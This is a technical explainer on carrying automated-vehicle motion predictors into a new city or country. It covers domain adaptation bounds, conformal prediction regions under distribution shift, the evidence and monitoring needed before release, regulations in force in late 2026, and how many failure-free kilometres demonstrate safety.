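### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a car will turn. If $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a model $h$ in the source and the target, then

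$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

The first term is the error rate in the source, which a company can measure on held-out drives.

The second term measures how much the input scenes differ. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all models that training could produce, for example one network with every possible setting of its weights. Two of these models may disagree at different rates on source scenes and target scenes. The term is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. Estimating it requires only the scenes, not the motion that followed. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source scenes from target scenes. If the classifier does no better than chance, the term is probably small, and if it separates the scenes perfectly, the term is close to 1.

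The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target error rates of $h^*$, the model in $\mathcal{H}$ for which that sum is smallest.

The bound follows from three facts. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus the second term. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

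A conditional shift enters the bound through $\lambda$. In the earlier made-up example of turning on red, 60% of waiting cars turn in the source country and 2% in the target, although the scenes look the same. The second term is therefore zero. A model trained in the source predicts "turn" and is wrong 40% of the time there. The best joint model predicts "wait", which is wrong 60% of the time in the source and 2% in the target, so $\lambda = 0.62$. The bound is $0.40 + 0 + 0.62 = 1.02$, and the source-trained model's true error rate in the target is 0.98. The bound holds but is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

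A company cannot estimate $\lambda$ from scenes without their recorded futures, because $\lambda$ depends on what road users in the target do next. Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in correct answers between two settings to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their example of spam filters, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but less reasonable where traffic rules differ. A company that has recorded enough futures in the target to estimate $\lambda$ can also measure the predictor's error there directly, so it doesn't need the bound.

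The second term can also be far too large. A network could probably distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic perfectly by the lane directions, which would make the term close to 1 even for a predictor that follows lanes correctly in both. Estimating the term from a limited sample adds a margin that grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$. For a network as small as EP, with 345,000 parameters, this margin would be about 17 with 500,000 scenes from each setting, if the network's complexity (its VC dimension) equals its number of parameters.

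So the formula is more useful for reasoning than for calculation. It also gives a reason to weight target data heavily when training on a mixture. If target errors have weight $w$ and source errors have weight $1-w$, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most $(1-w)$ times the sum of the formula's last two terms.

### A region with a known chance of containing the true position

Conformal prediction calculates how large a region must be to contain the true position with a chosen probability, without reducing the predictor's errors. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction.

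Suppose engineers want a circle that contains an oncoming car's position 3 seconds ahead in 95% of cases, so the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is 0.05. They take $n = 999$ recorded cases that the predictor has not trained on, measure the distance between the predicted and true positions in each, and sort these errors. The radius of the circle is the error with rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil = \lceil 0.95 \times 1000 \rceil = 950$$

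counting from the smallest.

This works if the 999 errors and the error of the next, unseen case are exchangeable, because the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It lies within the radius exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 95% (ignoring ties). This probability does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, although a worse predictor gets a bigger circle.

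The argument relies on exchangeability to give every rank the same probability. Exchangeability fails when the new case comes from another city with larger errors, but it can also fail within the same city. If the 999 clips come from ten drives in dry weather, they are not exchangeable with a clip from a rainy drive. Engineers can reduce this problem by taking one random clip from each of 999 drives.

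The 95% is an average over all scenes. A circle of fixed size might contain the true position in 99% of simple scenes and only 79% of scenes with turning traffic. If 80% of scenes are simple and the rest have turning traffic, the overall coverage is still 95%.

The 95% coverage guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 999 errors in the calibration set, a given circle's coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points and is below 95% nearly half the time. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed this variation with an image classifier and a target of 90%. Average coverage over 1,000 calibration sets was 90.1%, but coverage reached 90% for only 54.7% of the sets.

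To reach the target with all but a share $\beta$ of calibration sets, engineers can raise the level by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

For 999 errors and $\beta = 0.1$, the increase is 0.034, which means taking the 984th smallest error instead of the 950th. An exact calculation gives a smaller increase. With that smaller increase, coverage in the image experiment reached the target for 90.4% of calibration sets, while average coverage rose only to 91.2%.

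### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. One such event is that a prediction error falls within the radius. If this has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ in the source, its probability in the target can be lower by at most $d$:

$$\text{coverage in the target} \ge 1 - \alpha - d$$

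This short proof appears in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). With $d = 0.03$, the 95% circle still covers at least 92% of cases. To restore 95% coverage, engineers aim for 98% in the source and take the 980th smallest error.

Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also applies when the calibration cases come from different distributions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a textbook proof. The proof swaps the new case with a calibration case and measures how much this changes the distribution of the whole sequence. For independent cases, the swap changes two places, so the loss can be almost $2d$. With $d = 0.03$, the general bound would guarantee only 89% coverage. The simpler bound is enough when all the calibration cases come independently from one source distribution.

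The guarantee depends heavily on whether $d$ compares scenes or errors. Suppose the share of scenes with turning traffic rises from 20% to 50%, and the circle covers 79% of those scenes and 99% of the simple ones, as before. The distance between the two mixtures of scenes is at least 0.3, so the guarantee drops to 65% or less, although actual coverage is 89%. Barber and colleagues point out that the distance between the distributions of errors cannot exceed the distance between the distributions of the full data, and is often much smaller.

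Even so, at $d = 0.05$ the correction requires the 1,000th smallest of 999 errors, which does not exist, so the circle has to be infinitely large. Real moves may well produce a larger $d$. On the Shifts dataset, the average error was 31% higher in the new places than in Moscow. If errors followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre in Moscow and 1.31 metres in the new places, $d$ would be about 0.10.

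The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is better suited to shifts in which all errors grow somewhat. It allows most errors to change by up to $\eta$ metres and a share $\rho$ of them to change by any amount. Apart from a correction for the sample size, the radius is then the $(1-\alpha+\rho)$ quantile of the source errors, plus $\eta$. In the exponential example, 99% of errors grow by no more than 1.43 metres, so $\eta = 1.43$ and $\rho = 0.01$. The 96% quantile is 3.22 metres, which gives a finite radius of 4.65 metres. This is larger than it needs to be, since the uncorrected radius of 3.0 metres would cover 90% of cases in the target and 3.9 metres would be enough for 95%.

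Users of this method must know $\eta$ and $\rho$. Long and colleagues tested it on photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur and fog. Without a correction, coverage under noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the heaviest, against a target of 90%. One corrected version reliably reached the target only at the two mildest of five levels. Long and colleagues had used the shifted data to set $\eta$ and $\rho$, choosing values with which a related method would reach 90% at the mildest level. The guarantee did not cover shifts larger than those values allowed.

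### Whole paths and several road users

A planner needs a circle for each moment of the forecast, and the oncoming car must stay inside all of them. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, add up the permitted miss rates. If each of 30 moments has a 5% chance of a miss, the sum is 150%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95% for the whole path, each circle may miss only 0.17% of the time. With 999 calibration cases, each circle's radius must then be the largest calibration error at that moment. An 8-second forecast at ten moments per second has 80 moments, and 999 cases are too few to give a finite circle for each.

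The sum is pessimistic because misses tend to occur together. If the car brakes unexpectedly, the forecast will be wrong at many moments in a row. A better approach reduces each scene to one score, the largest error over all moments $\tau$ and road users $i$, after dividing by a typical error $\sigma$:

$$R = \max_{\tau,\, i} \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\tau,i} - y_{\tau,i} \rVert}{\sigma_{\tau,i}}$$

Suppose the typical errors $\sigma$ are 0.5, 1 and 2 metres after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. A car whose forecast is off by 0.4, 1.5 and 2.4 metres has ratios of 0.8, 1.5 and 1.2, so its score is the largest of these, 1.5. If the 950th smallest of 999 calibration scores is 2.2, the circles have radii of 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 metres. Each road user then has a 95% probability of staying inside its circles at all three moments. Badly chosen values of $\sigma$ make the circles larger than necessary but do not affect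 the guarantee, as long as the engineers choose them without looking at the calibration scores.

For a predictor that outputs six paths, the error can be defined as the distance from the true path to the nearest predicted one. The region then consists of six circles at each moment, and the planner has to avoid them all.

The maximum also makes the guarantee sensitive to traffic density. A scene with 30 road users has more chances of a large error than one with five. If the new city is busier, the scores will tend to be higher and coverage will fall, even if the predictor is just as accurate for each road user.

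### When only the mix of scenes changes

For a pure covariate shift, engineers can correct the calibration set itself. As Barber and colleagues explain, a method from 2019 weights each calibration error by how much more common its scene $x$ is in the target:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

In the example with turning traffic, simple scenes fall from 80% to 50% and get a weight of 0.625, while scenes with turning traffic rise from 20% to 50% and get a weight of 2.5. The radius is the smallest one that contains 95% of the total weight, counting the new case as an infinitely large error. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 errors give about as much information as 640 unweighted ones.

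The guarantee requires $p(y \mid x)$ to be the same in both settings, so this method cannot correct for a different rule on turning at a red light. It also requires the ratio $w(x)$, which is easy to calculate when there are only two kinds of scene but very hard for complete tracks and maps. If the source has no scenes with mopeds, no finite weight can make up for their absence. If the estimated ratio is wrong, the method can lose coverage even when there is no shift.

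Barber and colleagues propose weights that do not depend on the scene. When traffic changes gradually, recent cases can count for more. Suppose a company has one calibration case a day from 999 days, and the distribution moves by 0.0001 each day. With equal weights, their bound on the loss of coverage is about 10 percentage points. If each case counts 1% less than the one from the following day, the bound falls to 2 points. Discounting older cases faster would lower it further, but the circle would then depend on fewer cases. The company can use such weights without knowing how fast traffic changes, but it needs that rate to calculate the guarantee.

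### Adjusting the radius while driving

Adaptive conformal inference needs no estimate of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises it by 0.0005, which shrinks the next region slightly.

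Let $m_T$ be the average miss rate over the first $T$ forecasts. Whatever happens on the road, it satisfies

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.096 after 1,000 forecasts, so the average miss rate is at most 0.146. After 10,000 forecasts, the limit is about 0.06. The proof also gives a tighter upper limit. Since $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$, the average miss rate is at most $\alpha + (\alpha_1+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, or 0.056 after 1,000 forecasts.

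Even this better limit permits six misses in a row at the start, which would lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to −0.007. A negative value makes the region infinitely large, so the method cannot miss, but the planner is left with no free space. It then takes 14 successes to bring $\alpha_t$ back to zero.

A limit on the average miss rate over time does not guarantee a low miss rate in dangerous situations. A limit of 0.056 allows 56 misses in 1,000 forecasts, and all of them could happen during left turns across oncoming traffic, while the region is much larger than necessary on empty roads. The adjustment also comes late, because it can be made only after the true path is known.

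Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter periods and, unlike an earlier result by Gibbs and Candès, does not require the size of the shift to be known. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also corrects past errors after each new observation, but it still guarantees only a long-run average. Liang and colleagues keep the fixed radius until a statistical test detects that recent errors no longer match the calibration errors, then switch to an adaptive method, for which the guarantee is again an average over time.

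### Generating calibration data for the current traffic

Three recent methods are designed to provide a guarantee that holds during each drive. All three use model predictive control, in which the planner computes a short plan, carries out its first step and then plans again.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density, largely determines how the distribution changes. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for any value of this quantity. On the road, the vehicle measures the current value, generates 500 to 1,000 errors and uses them to calibrate its prediction regions. Because the generated errors don't exactly match the real ones, the method adds a margin for the distance $r$ between them.

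Rahaman and colleagues ran the test in a simple simulator with a two-lane corridor and two other road users. They created ten environments by changing the speeds and destinations of these road users, trained the generative model on five of the environments and tested it on all ten. The observed quantity was the average sideways speed. When the calibration data came from one fixed environment, the vehicle often collided if it planned only once at the start. Replanning prevented many collisions, even where coverage was poor. Both versions with a margin for $r$ kept coverage at the 90% target and avoided nearly all collisions.

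Rahaman and colleagues give several ways to set $r$. One version estimates it from target trajectories. The other calculates a limit on it, but the formula includes the generative model's error on held-out target data. Engineers can also tune $r$ by trial. If there are no data for the current conditions, the method borrows data from the most similar known conditions. This is plausible when traffic density rises from 20 to 25 vehicles per kilometre and the company has data for 15 and 30. It is much less plausible for a new country, because no measured quantity places its priority rules between those of two others.

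The proof also assumes that the planner always finds a plan that avoids every region, which may be impossible in dense traffic. Generating the errors and planning took up to half a second per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for planning alone.

### Recalibrating as other drivers react

Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own driving to future work. Binny and Dixit address these shifts by repeating the calibration. They deploy the planner, record how other road users move around it, compute a new radius and deploy the planner again. To avoid abrupt changes, they move the radius most, but not all, of the way to its new value in each round.

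Let $L_1$ be the most that the radius can change per unit change in the traffic, and $L_2$ the most that the traffic can change per unit change in the radius. If $L_1 L_2 < 1$, each round changes the traffic less than the previous one did, and the process converges to one stable combination of radius and traffic. If the product is 0.5, for example, the remaining difference from that combination at least halves in every round.

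Binny and Dixit simulated two or three vehicles crossing each other's paths. In the test with two, only one vehicle used conformal regions, with a permitted miss rate of 15%. In the test with three, all of them did, with a permitted rate of 10%. A run was successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided:

| Calibration | Two vehicles: missed | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: missed | Three vehicles: success |
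|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large in one test and far too small in the other, so feedback does not always shift errors in the same direction. Repeating the calibration corrected most of this, although with three vehicles the miss rate stayed slightly above 10% unless the predictor was also retrained. Without retraining, the regions in that test also began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so they did not stay at the stable point that the theory predicts.

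Here each deployment measures the size of the shift, so nobody has to supply it, but the vehicle must drive among other people before its regions are valid. Each round used 250 recorded interactions for calibration, and collecting these on a real road would require a safety driver. The company would also have to assume that $L_1 L_2 < 1$, since it cannot calculate how strongly real drivers respond. A small change in the vehicle's distance could make a driver switch from waiting to pulling out, and such a jump would violate the assumption.

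### Separate bounds for separate regions

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, also consider a planner whose behaviour changes the inputs. They divide the possible inputs, such as the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's position, into small regions and calibrate each one separately. They assume that, within a region, the error distributions at two inputs differ in total variation by at most a constant $L_R$ times the distance between the inputs. The shift inside a region of diameter $\Delta$ therefore cannot exceed $L_R \Delta$, however the planner drives.

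The same correction as before gives the radius. If the permitted miss rate is 15%, $L_R$ is 0.02 and the diameter is 2, the shift is at most 0.04, so the method uses the 89% quantile of the errors in that region instead of the 85% quantile.

They tested this on a simulated crosswalk, with 200 runs for each number of pedestrians, and compared it with an adaptive method that corrects its regions after each error:

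| Pedestrians | Success, separate regions | Success, adaptive | Speed, separate regions | Speed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

With a more complicated model of the vehicle, both methods succeeded in every run, and the method with separate regions was again faster. However, 200 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 1.5%. The theorem also permits a miss rate of 15% at each moment of the forecast, so much of the success is due to replanning every 0.1 seconds.

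Here the engineer specifies the size of the shift through $L_R$. With $L_R = 0$, which ignores the shift inside each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising $L_R$ lowered the rate to 0.3%. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest estimating $L_R$ from existing data or from the physical limits of how people move. They acknowledge that the assumption is weakest where a pedestrian suddenly stops giving way and crosses, which is also where a good bound matters most. A larger $L_R$ would cover such places but make the vehicle more hesitant everywhere, so they recommend a separate value for each region.

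The method also assumes that a given input leads to the same distribution of errors as it did during calibration. It therefore applies to a planner that approaches crosswalks faster than the one used to record the data, but not to pedestrians in another country who accept smaller gaps. Smaller regions reduce $\Delta$ but need more data. The experiment used 200,000 calibration samples for one stretch of road.

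### Using target recordings to set the radius

A company that moves a predictor to a new city usually has to drive there to measure the shift, even if it has a simulator. An automated vehicle's own motion is much easier to model than other people's, but Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) still had to run the real system to bound how far it departed from the simulated path in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*.

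Once the company has target recordings, it can calibrate on them directly, which takes far less data than measuring the shift. Measuring how the share of errors inside any given radius has changed, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 independent target errors. Split conformal prediction needs only 19 independent drives, with one random scene from each, to produce a 95% region. The region's radius is the largest of the 19 errors, since $0.95 \times 20 = 19$.

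That guarantee is an average over possible sets of 19 drives. With 59 drives, the company can be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 95% of future cases, because the chance that all 59 errors fall short of the required radius is only $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The largest error may be too big for the vehicle to move much, and more drives would allow a smaller radius with the same confidence. The result also applies only to traffic like that on the recorded drives, so 59 summer drives would provide no guarantee for driving in snow.

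## Evidence needed before release in a new setting

Recordings from 59 drives can show how large a predictor's error regions must be in a new city, but not that the vehicle is safe there without a person at the wheel. A safety manager, an outside assessor or a government authority has to approve driverless operation. They should ask for the evidence below in roughly increasing order of cost and risk, so that an early bad result can stop the move before the car acts on any forecast.

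1. A list of everything that changed, including streets, traffic rules, sensors, tracking software, map format, planner and the predictor's own weights. Where the company believes that something stayed the same, it should explain how it checked.
2. The loss on the target for each change, measured separately where possible, with at least one score that uses the probabilities.
3. Test results from target recordings that played no part in training, split by place. Miss rates of 12%, 13%, 12% and 27% in four equally busy districts average 16%, which hides the problem in the fourth.
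4. Results of silent running, in which the predictor makes forecasts during real drives but does not control the car.
5. Results of supervised driving, in which the car acts on the forecasts and a trained driver can take over.
6. Monitoring thresholds, and what the company will do when the fleet crosses each one.
7. A plan for withdrawal, including who can order it and how quickly the vehicles must stop carrying passengers.

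If the company retrains the predictor, it has to go back to the second item. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. When an assumption behind the training data turns out to be wrong, they say the company can either restrict the system to conditions where the assumption holds or change the system. In the example above, the company could release the vehicle in three districts and keep working on the fourth.

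### Silent running and supervised driving

During silent running, a person or an older version of the software drives. The new predictor receives live tracks, and engineers compare its forecasts with what the road users did a few seconds later. Unlike a test on a public dataset, silent running tests the predictor on the vehicle's own computer, with the vehicle's own tracking errors and delays.

Tesla does silent testing in its customers' cars, under the name shadow mode. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company has written more than 200 triggers that detect likely errors, for example in the estimated speed of another vehicle. The recordings collected by these triggers are used in the next round of training. The paper also notes that moving from silent testing to real operation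 needs its own safety argument, and that Tesla has not published one.

Silent running cannot provide that argument because it is open loop, meaning that other road users never react to the new software's plans. Engineers can also run the new planner silently, collect every case where its plan differs from what the driver did, and study those cases in simulation or on a test track.

Supervised driving exposes the software to other drivers' reactions. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers the training of test drivers who sit in the vehicle, but not of those who supervise it remotely. A good test driver takes over before a collision, so a drive without a collision may still contain a failure. The company should therefore simulate what would have happened without each takeover and count the resulting collisions.

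According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, Waymo predicts safety before release and then checks the prediction against results on the road. This is a reason to start with a few vehicles on a few streets and to expand only if the results match the prediction.

### Thresholds and withdrawal

A threshold can be a simple count. Suppose a company expects one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km, and its 20 vehicles each drive 200 km a day. It reviews the count every 50,000 km, which is about 29 times a year, and expects 0.5 stops each time. If stops occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

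| Rule for pausing the service | Chance of at least one false pause in a year | Chance of noticing a tenfold increase at one review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more stops | 34% | 88% |
| 4 or more stops | 5% | 73% |

The company should decide before release how many stops will lead to a review, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain them away. A single collision caused by a wrong forecast should be enough to lead to a review.

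The usual way to withdraw software is to restore the previous version. After a move to a new country, that version may never have been trained on local traffic, so restoring it could make matters worse. The operator may instead have to close some streets to the service or put drivers back in the vehicles. The withdrawal plan also has to cover vehicles carrying passengers when the order to withdraw arrives.

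### What the rules require in late 2026

Six standards and laws bear on such a release, but none sets a maximum minADE or miss rate for a predictor.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main subject | How it reaches the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022, voluntary | Hazards in a vehicle with no faults | Engineers trace each hazard to the part responsible |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | AI in road vehicles | Directly, including its training and test data |
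| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023, voluntary | Safety case for an autonomous product | Through claims that depend on machine learning |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved by vote, not yet in force | Vehicle and manufacturer | Through the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Driving system of fully automated vehicles | Through the safety case and arrangements with suppliers |
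| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Partly in effect | Vehicle and its self-driving features | Through the vehicle's behaviour |

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed, but not well enough. Abrecht and colleagues explain its causal chain for perception, and the chain also fits prediction. Suppose a predictor was trained in a country where nobody turns on red. In a new country, a car starts to turn on red (the triggering condition), the predictor gives the turn a probability of 2% (the output insufficiency), and the automated vehicle drives into the car's path (the hazardous behaviour). Clause 11 requires the company to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires it to monitor vehicles in use to check its estimate of that risk and find new risks as conditions change.

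Of the six, ISO/PAS 8800 applies most directly to a predictor, because it covers AI components and the data behind them. UL 4600, an American standard, centres on a safety case, a set of safety claims with arguments and evidence for each. An approver could ask for a claim such as "the predictor handles priority at unsigned junctions in Germany" and check whether the evidence comes from Germany.

The draft UN regulation, summarised in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), also relies on a safety case. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and regulators audit whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the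 manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the 24 June vote on the regulation and a start date of January 2027. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated late July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object within six months of the notice. A parallel text for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, is only a template that each country may turn into national rules.

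In the EU, most fully automated vehicles can get approval only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit only for automated valet parking. It also requires the operating manual for these systems to include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain. For vehicles on ordinary roads, the European Commission (2021) asked, in a draft of the application form, for the member states and areas where the system had been assessed against local traffic rules.

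A vehicle will need both technical approval and an authorisation before it can drive itself on British roads. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes that a vehicle must stay within the geographical limits of its authorisation and that its design must take account of the territory where it operates. The consultation closed in September, and CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on passenger services have already taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

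### Approving a vehicle or approving a component

Approving the whole vehicle makes sense because a bad forecast is harmless if the planner leaves enough room. But a supplier that sells one predictor to several carmakers then has no simple way to prove that the predictor is safe. The EU's March amendment makes the manufacturer responsible for arrangements with every organisation that helps develop the driving system, so a carmaker that buys a predictor should write access to the supplier's data and test results into the contract.

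GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the papers for regulators' October 2026 meetings. In one of them, Britain presents initial ideas for approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type, but responsibility could become unclear and suppliers might withhold information. A new vehicle's sensors could also give the system different tracks, so the British paper still proposes validation in vehicles.

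The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and changes to models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. That would save work, but a small update to the weights can erase what a predictor had learned about pedestrians. The audit would therefore have to check that the company repeats its tests for every type of road user and every place.

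Even a separate approval for the predictor would provide less evidence than it appears to. Fixed interfaces let engineers verify and update one module without reverifying the whole system. However, Ullrich and colleagues argue in their 2026 review of driving software that this approach works less well as prediction and planning come to depend on each other. An end-to-end system may have no separate predictor to approve, and Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

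### Three million kilometres without a failure

None of the approaches above removes the need to show that failures are rare in the target setting. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

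If each kilometre is a trial, showing fewer than one failure per million kilometres takes 3 million kilometres without a failure. The 20 vehicles in the earlier example would need 750 days. Each failure along the way adds to the distance:

| Failures observed | Distance needed to show fewer than one per million km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 million km |
| 3 | 7.8 million km |

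A safe vehicle can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one per 2 million km, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million km without a failure. At one per 10 million km, the chance is 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the kilometres are independent and that the software and conditions stay the same, so, strictly speaking, an update to the predictor restarts the count.

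Companies can learn faster from warning signs that are more common than collisions. The European Commission proposed such indicators at the UN group's October meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the area under the curve for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for following distance and 0.832 for time to collision. But the link between a warning sign and a crash can change too. If drivers in the new country routinely follow more closely, short gaps will be more common there but may not lead to crashes as often.

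Testing a component such as the predictor takes less driving if the company counts cases instead of kilometres. Suppose the vehicle makes one left turn across traffic every 2 km, and the planner or an emergency stop prevents a collision after 99.9% of badly wrong forecasts. To keep collisions in these turns below one per million kilometres, the predictor may be badly wrong in at most one turn in 500. Showing this takes 1,500 turns without such an error, or about 3,000 km of silent running. The company must also show that the planner or emergency stop is 99.9% effective, which takes 3,000 badly wrong forecasts without a collision. It can create these safely only in simulation or on a test track, so the result depends on how realistically other drivers react there.

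### How far source kilometres count

Companies that expand into a new setting have often already driven long distances elsewhere. The UK government cites Waymo's record in the United States, where its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles (about 91 million km). The government treats this as evidence that automated vehicles can do better than the average driver, but warns that results may differ for other companies and in Britain.

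Much of the evidence from such a fleet should still apply in the new setting. The brakes and computers are the same, and a stationary lorry is a hazard in London just as it is in Phoenix. If an approver ignored source kilometres, it would have to treat a company with a long safety record like one that has never driven. Requiring 3 million local kilometres before release could also delay a vehicle that would have prevented injuries.

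The bound of $3/n$ applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. Kilometres driven in the United States, however many, provide almost no evidence about how British drivers behave at a roundabout. Failures after a move are likely to occur where the countries differ. Fine-tuning also changes the predictor, so the one released is no longer the one tested in the source country.

An approver who counts each source kilometre as a fraction of a target kilometre would have to justify that fraction, and the driving record is not enough to determine it. With 60 million failure-free source kilometres, a fraction of 5% gives the required 3 million before the vehicle has driven anywhere in the new country.

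A better method is to separate familiar scenes from new ones. Suppose 90% of target driving closely resembles the source and 10% involves something new, such as unsigned junctions. For an overall confidence of 95%, the company can bound the failure rate in each part with 97.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.7. The 60 million source kilometres put an upper bound of about 0.06 per million km on the failure rate in familiar scenes. To demonstrate an overall rate below one per million km, the company needs about 390,000 failure-free kilometres in the new scenes.

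This method saves time only if the company seeks out new scenes. Collecting 390,000 km of them through ordinary driving would take 3.9 million km in total, more than the original 3 million. The method also assumes that familiar-looking scenes are no more dangerous in the target, which fails under a conditional shift. To be cautious, the approver could assume that failures in familiar-looking scenes occur at ten times the rate estimated from the source record, which would raise the requirement to about 830,000 km of new scenes.

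Silent running can test part of this assumption. If the predictor makes clearly larger errors in the familiar scenes in the new country than at home, the company should reclassify those scenes as new and stop counting source kilometres for them. Similar errors support the comparison, but they do not show that other drivers will react to the vehicle the same way.
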